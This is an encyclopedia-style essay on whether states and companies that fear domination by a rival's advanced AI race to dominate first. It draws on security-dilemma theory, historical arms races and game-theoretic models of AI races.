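# Whether groups that fear being dominated by AI race to dominate first

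## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The claim that groups race to dominate because they fear being dominated is a theory about the causes of conflict, which writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up in recent years. According to the theory, a government or company that wants only to be left alone may, for that reason, seek enough power to dominate everyone else. Its rivals notice and do the same. Similar ideas long predate AI. Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of growing Athenian power, Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that people without a common ruler have reason to attack one another simply because they distrust each other, and the economist Thomas Schelling worked through similar logic for the nuclear age. AI differs in how much the winner could gain, because some experts think the first group to build sufficiently advanced AI could overpower all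 the others and remain dominant permanently.

As of December 2026 the strongest AI systems come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Chinese developers some months behind. Several companies say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the best people across all mental work. Some aim past it, at superintelligence: AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, count both Meta and China's Alibaba among the established firms that now do so openly. (Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI of every kind, which is a different thing.)

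Officials in the United States and China describe AI as a matter of national power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" to show how firmly the idea of a race has taken hold in the United States. China's State Council, in its 2017 plan for AI, called it a strategic technology that will lead the future and a new focus of international competition. The Chinese wording is more restrained, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing at all. In public, at least, China neither talks nor behaves like a country determined to reach superintelligence before the United States.

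### The four steps

For the theory to be true of any particular group and its rival, four things have to happen in order:

1. A group believes that advanced AI could let someone dominate everyone else.
2. It fears that a rival will get there first.
3. It tries to get there first itself, rather than bargain with the rival, find allies or build defences.
4. The rival sees this and does the same.

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three camps, and only one, the "dominance doctrine", holds the opening belief. Its members expect AI systems to take over most of the work of AI research at some point. Human researchers would then no longer limit progress, and whoever was slightly ahead at that moment would pull further ahead every month. The leader would then use its lead to build weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate or missile defences good enough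 to neutralise a nuclear deterrent. People in the "extinction" camp accept much of this timetable but expect that nobody, including the winner, would be able to control the result. Those in the "replacement" camp expect AI to automate a great deal of work but never to let one actor defeat all the others by force. Many experts hedge between the three camps.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the dominance camp is right only if the jump in military power is extremely fast or sudden and can defeat nuclear retaliation. With a gradual improvement, other states could run their own projects and keep up. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it quite unclear whether anyone could meet these conditions. But they add that this may not matter much for the risk of conflict, since foreign governments will act on what they perceive, even if they are mistaken.

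The fear is that a rival might control AGI first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for racing from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while competitors do not can take control over them; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that control; and some other actor is already racing or probably will. Without the last assumption, the case for racing loses its urgency. The assumptions leave out how the rival will react, and a good part of the paper's objection rests on that omission. A country that races makes its opponent more likely to race, so it cannot treat the opponent's behaviour as fixed.

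A frightened group does not have to race, although that step in the theory is the easiest to take for granted. Levy's *Preventive War* lists the options for states that expect to fall behind: securing allies, building up arms, covert action, other forms of containment, and reviving their own economies. Katzke and Futerman would add an agreement not to build superintelligence, with inspections to check that each side complies. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed instead that the United States first make sure it will win and then offer China a deal. So a defender of the theory needs to explain why fear should lead to racing in particular, not just show that people are afraid.

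The rival has to notice the effort and read it as a threat to itself. This can happen even when the first group had someone else in mind. A company that thinks it is competing with another domestic firm, for example, may alarm a foreign government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts responded to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. The US government has since given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military awards with a ceiling of $200 million, which is unlikely to have weakened that impression.

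### Domination, advantage and striking first

One group dominates another when it can impose its will on the other and the other cannot effectively resist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* entry gives the everyday example of a boss who can fire anyone at will. The boss has never threatened a particular employee, but that employee has seen colleagues fired and so does whatever the boss asks.

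Philosophers disagree about whether power that nobody uses amounts to domination. Philip Pettit and others in the republican tradition think it does, because the slaves of a kind master are still slaves. Critics answer that this makes domination trivial, since any strong person could overpower a weaker one, and some of them reserve the word for actual or attempted interference. The republican reading is more useful for understanding fear of AI. It explains why a rival's promise of good behaviour may not calm anyone, since even a well-meaning rival would still have overwhelming power.

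A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can get its way against all rivals and keep that position. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which says the lead must be large enough for "complete world domination". A supermarket would have a small-scale version if it had beaten its competitors and owned every other plot in town where a shop could stand, so that no new ones could open. How long the lead lasts matters as much as its size. Patell and Guest point out that a country that expects to catch up eventually needs reassurance only until then, whereas a country facing permanent inferiority needs it forever.

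A race is a competition in which each side speeds up because it wants to reach a capability before the other. Two commuters who both walk faster to get the last free seat on a train are in a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define the word more strictly than most people do. On their account, a group races only if the wish to arrive first is the main driver of what it does about AI, and a race must have a finishing line, so they say nobody can run a GDP race. The research organisation RAND (2026) divides national competition over AI into five distinct races, including the race to develop AGI, the race to gain military power from AI and the race to adopt it across the economy. Of those three, only the race to AGI has anything like a finishing line, so a country could compete hard in the other two without fitting Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's account.

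Preemption and prevention both involve striking first, and people often confuse them. Preemption is striking because the other side's attack seems imminent, as when a man in a quarrel sees the other's arm go back and punches first. Prevention is striking or sabotaging now because the other side is expected to be stronger later, as when a boy picks a fight with his younger cousin this summer because the cousin will be taller by next summer. Levy distinguishes them by what the attacker wants. Those who preempt do not want a war but feel they have no choice, while those who act preventively want one soon, to avoid fighting on worse terms later. Levy uses "prevention" only for military force, but for AI it makes sense to include sabotage, since a cyberattack that wrecked a rival's data centres would serve the same purpose as a bomb.

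Racing is strictly neither of these, because the racer leaves the other side's projects intact and tries to get ahead of them. But a race that began from fear could still end in a preventive attack. Amadori and colleagues describe how a winner might use its advantage to shut down every other AI programme, by threats or by force, so that nobody could challenge it again.

### Why frightened and ambitious groups look alike

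A security seeker is a group that wants to keep what it has and would not attack if it felt safe. An expansionist wants to gain at others' expense even when it is safe. The theory is about security seekers. If the groups building advanced AI are expansionists, they may race just as hard, but for reasons other than fear.

It is difficult to tell from outside whether a state is insecure or expansionist, which the political scientist Charles Glaser calls "greedy". The main reason, he explained in GW Research (2011), is that a state preparing to defend itself can look just like one preparing to attack, and the problem is worst when attacking would be easy. During the Cold War, Americans drew opposite conclusions from the same Soviet policy. Hawks saw a state intent on changing the world order and wanted more weapons, while doves saw a nervous state reacting to American threats and wanted cooperation.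 It matters who is right because the remedies differ. Glaser writes in *Fear Factor* (2024) that the standard prescription for a greedy state is to deter it, but that with an insecure one policymakers have to reckon with the security dilemma, in which what one side does to protect itself makes the other side less safe.

Motives can remain disputed even in hindsight. Historians have argued since the nineteenth century over whether Rome conquered the Mediterranean out of fear of its neighbours, which is close to the Romans' own account, or out of a desire for plunder and glory. Some now think it is unproductive to choose between the two explanations.

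Defensive and offensive measures resemble each other even more closely with AI. A moat is useful only for defense, but a decisive strategic advantage has no purely defensive version, because any lead big enough to remove all danger from a rival would also let its holder rule that rival. Katzke and Futerman observe that American advocates of racing present it as a way to stop adversaries from gaining military superiority, not as a bid for hegemony. They add that it must sound different in other countries. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of democracies achieving "robust military superiority" and of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union fell apart. A planner in Beijing or Moscow could reasonably take that as a threat to the survival of the state.

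Motives also change. Patell and Guest note that governments replace their personnel and individual leaders revise their aims, perhaps especially when great power comes within reach. A group that sincerely seeks security today could become expansionist by the time it wins.

### Other reasons to race, and how to tell

Groups may race to build AI for simpler reasons than fear of domination. The paper *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists some of them: people tend to build whatever they find they can build, scientists want to extend knowledge, and the potential profits are enormous. Groups may also want the prestige of being seen to be first, or simply want power. The same conduct often fits more than one of these explanations. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's declared pursuit of "global AI dominance", a phrase that fits ambition and fear equally well.

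A developer may also race because it fears that a careless rival will lose control of its AI and cause a disaster for everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "benevolent preemption" for the reasoning of a developer who hurries so that a careful group will be first to build the technology. Despite the name, this is a form of racing and involves no attack on rivals. This fear is easy to confuse with the one in the theory, but the developer need not think that the rival wants to dominate.

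Asking the people involved for their reasons will not tell us much about their motives. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry, which has an interest in the resulting policies; some of the lobbyists probably believe what they say, and others may be exaggerating the danger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists, among the causes of the present race, a human tendency to hold beliefs that match one's interests and to see oneself as doing good. A developer motivated by profit may therefore sincerely report acting out of fear.

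Behaviour is a better guide to whether fear of domination drives a group. If it does, the group's effort should rise with the threat it perceives, fall when the threat recedes, and slow after credible reassurance.

Levy's hypotheses about preventive war suggest that a threat should count as bigger when the shift in power is larger, faster or more likely to be permanent, and when the rival is more likely to exploit it. Rising effort alone is fairly weak evidence that a group fears domination, because a company that cares only about money will also speed up when a competitor releases a better product. Comparing how a group responds to hostile and friendly rivals can help separate fear from commercial motives. An American firm can lose as many customers to a British competitor as to a Chinese one, so if it speeds up only when the Chinese competitor advances, money is probably not its only motive.

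When the threat recedes, a group driven by fear has less reason to hurry, while one driven by ambition faces fewer obstacles and can be expected to keep going. But large projects acquire staff, budgets and political supporters, so a project that began in fear may continue for other reasons after the fear has gone. Continued effort is therefore evidence that fear is not sustaining the project, but it does not prove that fear never started it.

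Of the three tests, credible reassurance best separates fear from other motives, though it is probably the rarest in practice. A rival's promise not to dominate gives a group a reason to slow down only if the group feared domination. It gives no such reason to a company worried about revenue, a government that wants the glory of being first, or a scientist with an interesting problem, and an expansionist would take advantage of it. In GW Research, Glaser makes the related point that a state which returns cooperation when it would otherwise have armed shows that greed is not its motive. The reassurance has to be credible, which for Patell and Guest means that the adversary believes the other side will keep its word. A group that ignores a promise it has little reason to believe may still be afraid. The reassurance does not have to be complete. Rivals will usually be unsure whether a decisive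 advantage is possible, whether the other side is about to get one, and whether it would use it against them. Patell and Guest think that under this much doubt, even a modest gain in confidence could keep a government from starting a preventive war. If the same holds for racing, partial reassurance should produce at least some slowing.

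## How two groups that only want safety can push each other into arming

Two groups can want only safety and still arm against each other. Hobbes gave an early version of the reasoning in *Leviathan*. Where no ruler protects people from one another, most might be happy with what they have, but a few enjoy conquest for its own sake, and nobody can be sure who they are. Hobbes concluded that this is enough to force even contented people to overpower others while they can, because those who only defend themselves will not last long.

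The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for this problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He was writing early in the nuclear arms race but thought the pattern was as old as human society. In his account, groups that live side by side with no authority above them have to worry that others will attack, dominate or annihilate them. Even if none of them is wicked or mistaken, they gather power to escape the power of the others, which makes the others less secure and compels them to prepare for the worst.

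The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same idea at about the same time but was more pessimistic. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), his 1951 book *History and Human Relations* offered no hope that leaders could overcome their mutual suspicion. Butterfield thought this was partly because leaders feel their own fear vividly and know they mean the other side no harm, so they cannot see why it would be afraid of them. When the other side arms, they take this as proof of bad intentions.

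At a 1949 US Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the treaty was aimed solely at aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Senator Tom Connally agreed, comparing the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. By this reasoning, the Soviets would object only if they planned aggression. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used the exchange to argue that the dilemma is worse when leaders do not know it exists. Such leaders think more weapons cost only money, so when in doubt they "play it safe" and build them.

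Jervis's article is the standard account, and it starts with Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters will all eat well if each stays at his post until they catch the stag. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, so none has a reason to desert partners he trusts. But a hunter who doubts the others should go for the rabbit first, and if he voices his doubts, he gives the others a reason to do the same.

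Jervis gave three reasons why cooperation is harder in international politics than in the stag hunt. Governments cannot bind their successors, so a peaceful neighbour may not stay peaceful. States often try to protect what they have by controlling territory or supplies beyond their borders. And many of the things that make one state safer make others less safe, which is the security dilemma. People can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbours, but Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its imports, and any navy that large could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

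Jervis found this logic in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, they would spend a lot of money and be no better off, but Britain would avoid the worst case. The memorandum therefore favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

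In Jervis's view, the strength of the dilemma depends most on how much a state stands to lose if it holds back and its rival does not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was largely about this risk. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin that a Soviet lead would not endanger it, while supporters thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got there first. People who disagree about whether AI could ever give anyone a decisive strategic advantage are having much the same argument.

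### What makes the dilemma better or worse

Jervis thought the severity of the dilemma depends mainly on two conditions, and the first is whether attacking is easier than defending. This is partly a matter of cost. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attacking force, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the build-ups shrink until they stop. If attack is cheaper, each answer has to be larger than the build-up that provoked it. Timing also matters. When striking first gives a large advantage, a crisis gives both sides a reason to strike, even if neither wants war. Jervis compared this to a policeman in a dark alley who faces a suspect apparently holding a weapon.

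Leaders' beliefs about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage matter more than the facts. Before 1914, Europe's generals remembered Bismarck's short, easy wars and expected the next one to be similar, so each army was in a hurry to attack. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. If the armies had known this, Jervis wrote, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. The navies understood the danger that mines, submarines and coastal guns posed to an attacking fleet, so at the start of the war each prepared to defend itself.

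Jervis's other condition is whether outsiders can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. A state that buys only fortresses and fixed guns protects itself without threatening anyone, and a neighbour that buys something else gives warning of its plans. In practice the distinction is unclear. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Jervis accepted such cases but still thought most weapons lean clearly enough towards offence or defence to be informative.

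The two conditions give four possible worlds. The safest is one where defence is easier than attack and defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. In the opposite world, which Jervis called "doubly dangerous", attack is the best protection, everyone buys the same weapons, and states that want only to keep what they have will behave like aggressors. He thought Europe before 1914 came close to this, at least in the minds of its leaders. He thought most of history belongs to a milder world, where the weapons look alike but defence is easier.

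Not everyone accepts Jervis's first condition. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) uses a formal model of two states with no authority above them, along with some historical examples, to argue that a greater advantage for attackers can leave states better off under certain conditions. So it is probably safer to treat the condition as a tendency than as a law.

### Where AI falls

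Whether AI favours attack or defence is unsettled and probably depends on the kind of AI. If abilities improve gradually, a group can bear coming second. The hard case is superintelligence that could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of offence and defence. Each side stays safe because it could destroy the other's cities after an attack, so weapons that can only retaliate are defensive. Anything that would protect a country from retaliation, such as a working missile shield or a way to find and sink the other side's missile submarines, is offensive because it would free its owner to attack. Jervis thought a nuclear world would be about as stable as it could be if both sides relied on submarines that nobody could find. Most of the advantages that the dominance camp expects from superintelligence would end this stability. A government might sincerely describe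 an AI-designed missile shield as protection for its citizens, but its rivals would have good reason to see it as preparation for a first strike.

Attackers may also have the advantage before anyone has built superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman note that the strictest security measures would require a project to concentrate its people and machines in a few places, which would make it more vulnerable to a single attack. A side that expects to fall behind would then have a reason to strike early.

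Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about the second condition. They borrow a test from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who assess how hard it is to control a technology with both civilian and military uses. Control is harder when outsiders can't easily tell the uses apart and when the technology is deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Both are true of AI in general, so Katzke and Futerman expect attempts to control all military AI to fail. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to control, because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy would depend on it until somebody finished it. They add that this could change if developers learn to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

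Satellites may show that a rival is building superintelligence, which would help verify a ban, but they cannot show whether the rival wants it for protection or for conquest. This fails Jervis's condition that defensive arms be distinguishable from offensive ones. A state can prove its good intentions by not building superintelligence, but it has no visibly defensive way to build it. If superintelligence could do what the dominance camp expects, it belongs in Jervis's "doubly dangerous" world, where offense has the advantage and looks the same as defense.

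A group can also alarm its rival without building anything. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation exercise in Paris in which the American team tried to slow Chinese AI by blocking all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the world's most advanced chip factories are. This was a moderator's ruling, not a real government's response, but it shows how a rival can see a move meant to preserve a lead as the start of an attack.

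### Spirals and deterrence

Two groups that want only security can still frighten each other. Each side takes a defensive step, the other sees it as a threat and responds, and relations get worse although neither wanted a conflict. Jervis called this process the spiral model, and Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes the security dilemma as its rational foundation. The remedy is to reassure the other side.

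The deterrence model instead assumes an expansionist opponent, who tests how much it can get and takes each concession as a sign that it can safely demand more. In this model, war comes because nobody stopped the expansionist early enough, so the way to prevent it is to be firm. Deterrence theorists may even argue that an arms race can prevent a war by making the expected losses too great for anyone to start one.

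Each remedy makes the other problem worse, because firmness confirms a frightened state's fears and kindness encourages an expansionist one. British leaders in the 1930s had learnt from the First World War to worry about spirals, and they treated Hitler as a nationalist with limited and partly fair grievances. Jervis thought their policy would have been a good one if Germany had really been like that.

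Past arms negotiations do not settle which remedy is better, because the same approach succeeded with one opponent and failed with another. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) reviews several cases. Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, a pause in building battleships, but the Germans took a hard line. In 1935 Germany agreed to keep its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, but Hitler did not intend to honour the agreement. His propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, explained in 1940 that the regime had kept its enemies in the dark until it was better armed than they were. But both sides may have been sincere about the 1963 test ban treaty, and Ronald Reagan, who had called the Soviet Union an evil empire, later concluded very successful arms control talks with it.

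The amount a state builds is an unreliable sign of whether it wants to expand. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack it successfully, and asked what the extra weapons were for. He was right about Hitler, but Jervis warns that this kind of inference often goes wrong, because states underestimate how threatening they look and so fail to see why a rival might feel it needs more. The inference is even weaker for advanced AI, because if being second means being at the winner's mercy, a frightened government can never say it has enough.

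### How a few hostile types can tip everyone

In a plain stag hunt, sensible leaders who know that neither side wants to arm can simply agree not to. Baliga and Sjöström's model shows how a small doubt about what the other side wants can lead both to arm.

Two sides decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both score 0. Building lowers a side's score by c, which includes money and whatever else its leader privately gives up or gains. Each side knows only its own c. If only one side builds, it scores 1 − c and the other scores −d. If both build, each scores −c.

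Let p be the chance that the other side builds. Building is then worth (1 − p) · 1 − c on average, and holding back is worth −p · d. So a side should build if

c < (1 − p) · 1 + p · d.

Suppose each side's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and d is 12. A side whose cost is below 1 will build no matter what it expects the other side to do, because the gain of 1 alone exceeds its cost. Such sides make up 10% of possible opponents, and the other 90% would like it best if nobody built.

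Each side can work this out, so each knows that p is at least 10%. Putting 10% into the formula raises the limit from 1 to 2.1, so everyone with a cost below 2.1 will build, which is 21% of possible opponents. Each side can work that out too, and at 21% the limit rises to 3.31. The share who build then goes to 33%, 46%, 61%, 77%, 95%, and finally everyone. All this reasoning happens before either side starts building, and it leads two governments that both wanted peace to build.

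With d at 6 the process fizzles out. The first 10% bring in another 5%, those bring in another 2.5%, and the total stops at 20%. The result is the same from the other direction. Even if each side began by assuming that the other was certain to build, only the 60% with costs below 6 would want to build in response. Knowing that, only 40% would, then 30%, and so on down to 20%. (This case lies outside Baliga and Sjöström's theorem, which assumes that being left behind is worse than the highest possible cost of building.)

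With these costs, the tipping point is d = 10. Below it, the share who build is 1 divided by (11 − d), or 20% at d = 6, a third at d = 8 and half at d = 9. Fear of being left behind therefore has a modest effect at first and a very large one near the tipping point. The number of hostile types matters little. If a side gained only 0.01 by building alone, one possible opponent in a thousand would build regardless. Yet with d at 12, everyone would still build in the end, although the reasoning would take about thirty steps instead of eight.

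The contagion can stop if leaders with low costs of arming are rare enough. In the example every cost is equally likely, so each group that arms can tip a slightly more reluctant one. If most possible opponents had costs near the top of the range, too few would arm to tip the next group. The contagion also requires a lot of uncertainty on both sides. Baliga and Sjöström show that it cannot occur if even one side's preferences are known to both.

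Talking can help as well, even when promises can't be enforced and every type has a reason to sound friendly, since each wants its opponent to disarm. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, the very hostile types and the ordinary ones both send a friendly message. An intermediate type, which would build only if it expected the other side to, sends a hostile one. When both messages are hostile, each side learns that the other is not a very hostile type, and neither builds. If one message is friendly and the other hostile, both build. If both are friendly, the ordinary types hold back and accept a small risk that the other side is very hostile and will build anyway. When the very hostile types are rare enough, this reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to nearly zero. The solution is delicate, and it is hard to imagine governments following it exactly.

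The model fits the fear of domination well in that its result depends mostly on d, the loss from being left behind, and domination by a rival would be an extremely large d. But Baliga and Sjöström assume that the gain from building alone is small, which fits less well because a decisive strategic advantage would be about the largest gain available. They note that when the first mover's advantage is large, the situation is more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma, in which talk is useless. If building alone gained a side 10 instead of 1, essentially everyone in the example would build, even if they feared nobody.

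### Which game is AI?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, so an agreement needs enforcement. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to, so they can keep an agreement without enforcement if each is confident enough that the other will cooperate.

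Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They begin with an example that seems to count against this. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. A state that cares only about its survival regards these two outcomes as equally bad, so it will build superintelligence and accept the 10% risk, even though human extinction could result.

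But the 20% is not a fact of nature. China's decision depends partly on what it expects the United States to do, and if the chance of a Chinese project fell below 10%, the same cautious state would hold back. Katzke and Futerman add the risk that racing starts a war, and the risk that whoever controls the system takes over the government at home. They conclude that both countries would prefer that nobody build, and set out the situation with these payoffs, the first number in each pair belonging to side A:

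| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(The original table has the 0, 2 and the 2, 0 in each other's places. Taken literally, that would make holding back the best choice whatever the other side did, which contradicts the argument around it.)

With these numbers, A needs very little trust in B for restraint to be the better choice. If q is the chance that B holds back, A can expect 10q from restraint and 1 + q from building, so restraint is better whenever q is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even very imperfect inspections could be good enough. But the result depends heavily on the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint. If that payoff were only 3, A would need to think B more likely than not to hold back. The table illustrates their view that a race would be disastrous and is not separate evidence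 for it.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, take no position on how disastrous a race would be. In their model two countries each choose a baseline pace of development or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets A, and the other gets a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. And if either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm, H, from accidents, misuse or war. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

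(0.5 − x)(A − B) > H.

A country gains by being the only one to accelerate, but this also creates danger for everyone, itself included. When the danger is larger than the gain, keeping to the baseline becomes stable and the game is a trust dilemma.

Some invented numbers show the switch. Let winning be worth 100 and coming second 20, and let a slower country have a 25% chance of beating a faster one. The left side is then 0.25 × 80, or 20. A country's payoffs are as follows:

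| | Shared harm of 10 | Shared harm of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |

A country with a cautious rival gains by accelerating when the harm is 10, so mutual caution doesn't last, but it loses by accelerating when the harm is 30. In both columns, though, a country whose rival accelerates should accelerate too. The harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so staying cautious after a rival accelerates doesn't make a country any safer. Abraham and colleagues list this among their simplifications. If two reckless projects made catastrophe more likely than one, a frightened country would have at least some reason not to follow its rival.

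The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Katzke and Futerman assume that the shared danger is larger than the prize and get a trust dilemma. Abraham and colleagues make no such assumption and get a prisoner's dilemma only where the prize is larger. Two later works find the same dividing line. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. It finds that possible "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes make matters worse, and that only adding risks that build up for everyone could create conditions for cooperation.

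*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the race becomes a trust dilemma once the chance of catastrophe passes a certain threshold. The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two matter equally. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could be stable. One reader objected that winning might let an individual leader escape death from old age, which would make the prize much larger than the essay assumes.

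In the essay's model, how bad it would be to lose doesn't change which game the two sides are playing. If neither builds, neither loses, so a side that trusts its rival to hold back has no defeat to fear. But fear of domination raises the amount of trust a side needs before it should hold back. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, and payoffs of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for catastrophe, a side should hold back when it is at least 44% confident that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be at least 71% confident.

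Fear does more damage in Abraham and colleagues' model, where mutual restraint only slows both countries down and one of them still comes second. The worse it is to come second, the larger A − B becomes, and the more likely the game is to be a prisoner's dilemma. This second difference between the models matters for what rivals should try to agree on. A deal not to build removes the danger of domination for as long as it holds, while a deal to build carefully leaves that danger in place and gives each side a reason to cheat.

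When a prisoner's dilemma repeats indefinitely, the threat of later punishment can keep both sides from cheating. That threat is weaker in a race to AGI, because AGI arrives only once and after that it may be too late to punish anyone. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation survives more easily if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. Shorter timelines therefore make restraint harder, regardless of how each side feels about its rival.

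In all of these models, both sides have the same view of the danger, which is probably the models' least realistic feature. An American government might think catastrophe likely and suspect that Beijing does not, or the other way round. A rival that thought the risk was small would build regardless of what anyone else did, like the low-cost types in Baliga and Sjöström's model. If each side suspects the other of thinking this way, two governments that are both terrified of superintelligence could still race to build it.

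### Is seeking dominance the rational response?

The political scientist John Mearsheimer thinks states cannot get the better information that could prevent a race. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the main statement of offensive realism, he assumes that no authority stands above states, that great powers always have some ability to attack, that no state can be certain of another's intentions, and that states want above all to survive. He concludes that a state is safest when it is so strong that no other can threaten it. A rational state will therefore take opportunities to gain power at others' expense, even if it only wants security, and it will not stop once its power matches theirs.

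This is very nearly the theory that fear of domination leads to attempts at domination, except that Mearsheimer sees no error in it. He thought dominating the whole world was practically impossible, because armies cannot easily cross oceans to conquer other great powers. He made an exception for a state with such clear nuclear superiority that it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. A decisive strategic advantage from AI would be a similar exception. If such an advantage is possible, offensive realism predicts that great powers will try very hard to get it.

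Defensive realists such as Jervis and Glaser accept most of the starting assumptions but reject the conclusion. They argue that states can often get enough security without dominating anyone, and that bids for dominance tend to backfire because they frighten others into arming and joining forces. For example, Bismarck wanted to preserve the existing order after 1871, but his earlier wars had made other governments so mistrustful that he struggled to get their help. Defensive realists also think that states can learn something about each other's motives, for instance from the kinds of weapons they buy or give up.

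Mearsheimer's best reply is that motives change, and Jervis himself says that no leader can bind a successor. Reassurance is also risky, because the steps that would most convincingly show a state to be harmless often leave it exposed if its rival turns out to be expansionist.

The two schools are closer than they sound when attack is easy and weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence. Jervis wrote that security seekers in that situation must act like aggressors. His example is revolutionary France in 1799, whose leaders wanted only to keep what the Revolution had already won and believed they could do so only by attacking. France's defensive motive made no difference to its neighbours. The schools therefore disagree mostly about how often this situation arises. Mearsheimer thinks it is normal for great powers, while Jervis thinks it is rare.

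Whether AI creates such a world depends on whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. If it is not, a bid for one will frighten rivals and bring little in return, as defensive realists would expect. If it is possible, Mearsheimer's argument still depends on the assumption that trying to dominate makes a state safer than not trying. That is often plausible for conventional power, since a larger army does not usually turn on the country that raised it. Katzke and Futerman deny it for superintelligence. A project that could overpower every rival would give those rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, and even if no rival attacked, its builders might lose control of it. A state that cares only about survival would have to weigh both dangers against the danger of being dominated. The size of these dangers is partly a technical question that no theory of international relations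 can answer.

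## When a rival's expected rise makes acting now look safer than waiting

A group that fears a rival can attack it instead of trying to outbuild it, either because it thinks the rival is about to attack (preemption) or because it expects to be weaker later (prevention).

The usual illustration of preemption is a burglary. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and the other may be about to only for the same reason. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear can build on itself in this way when both sides calculate carefully, and concluded that it mostly cannot.

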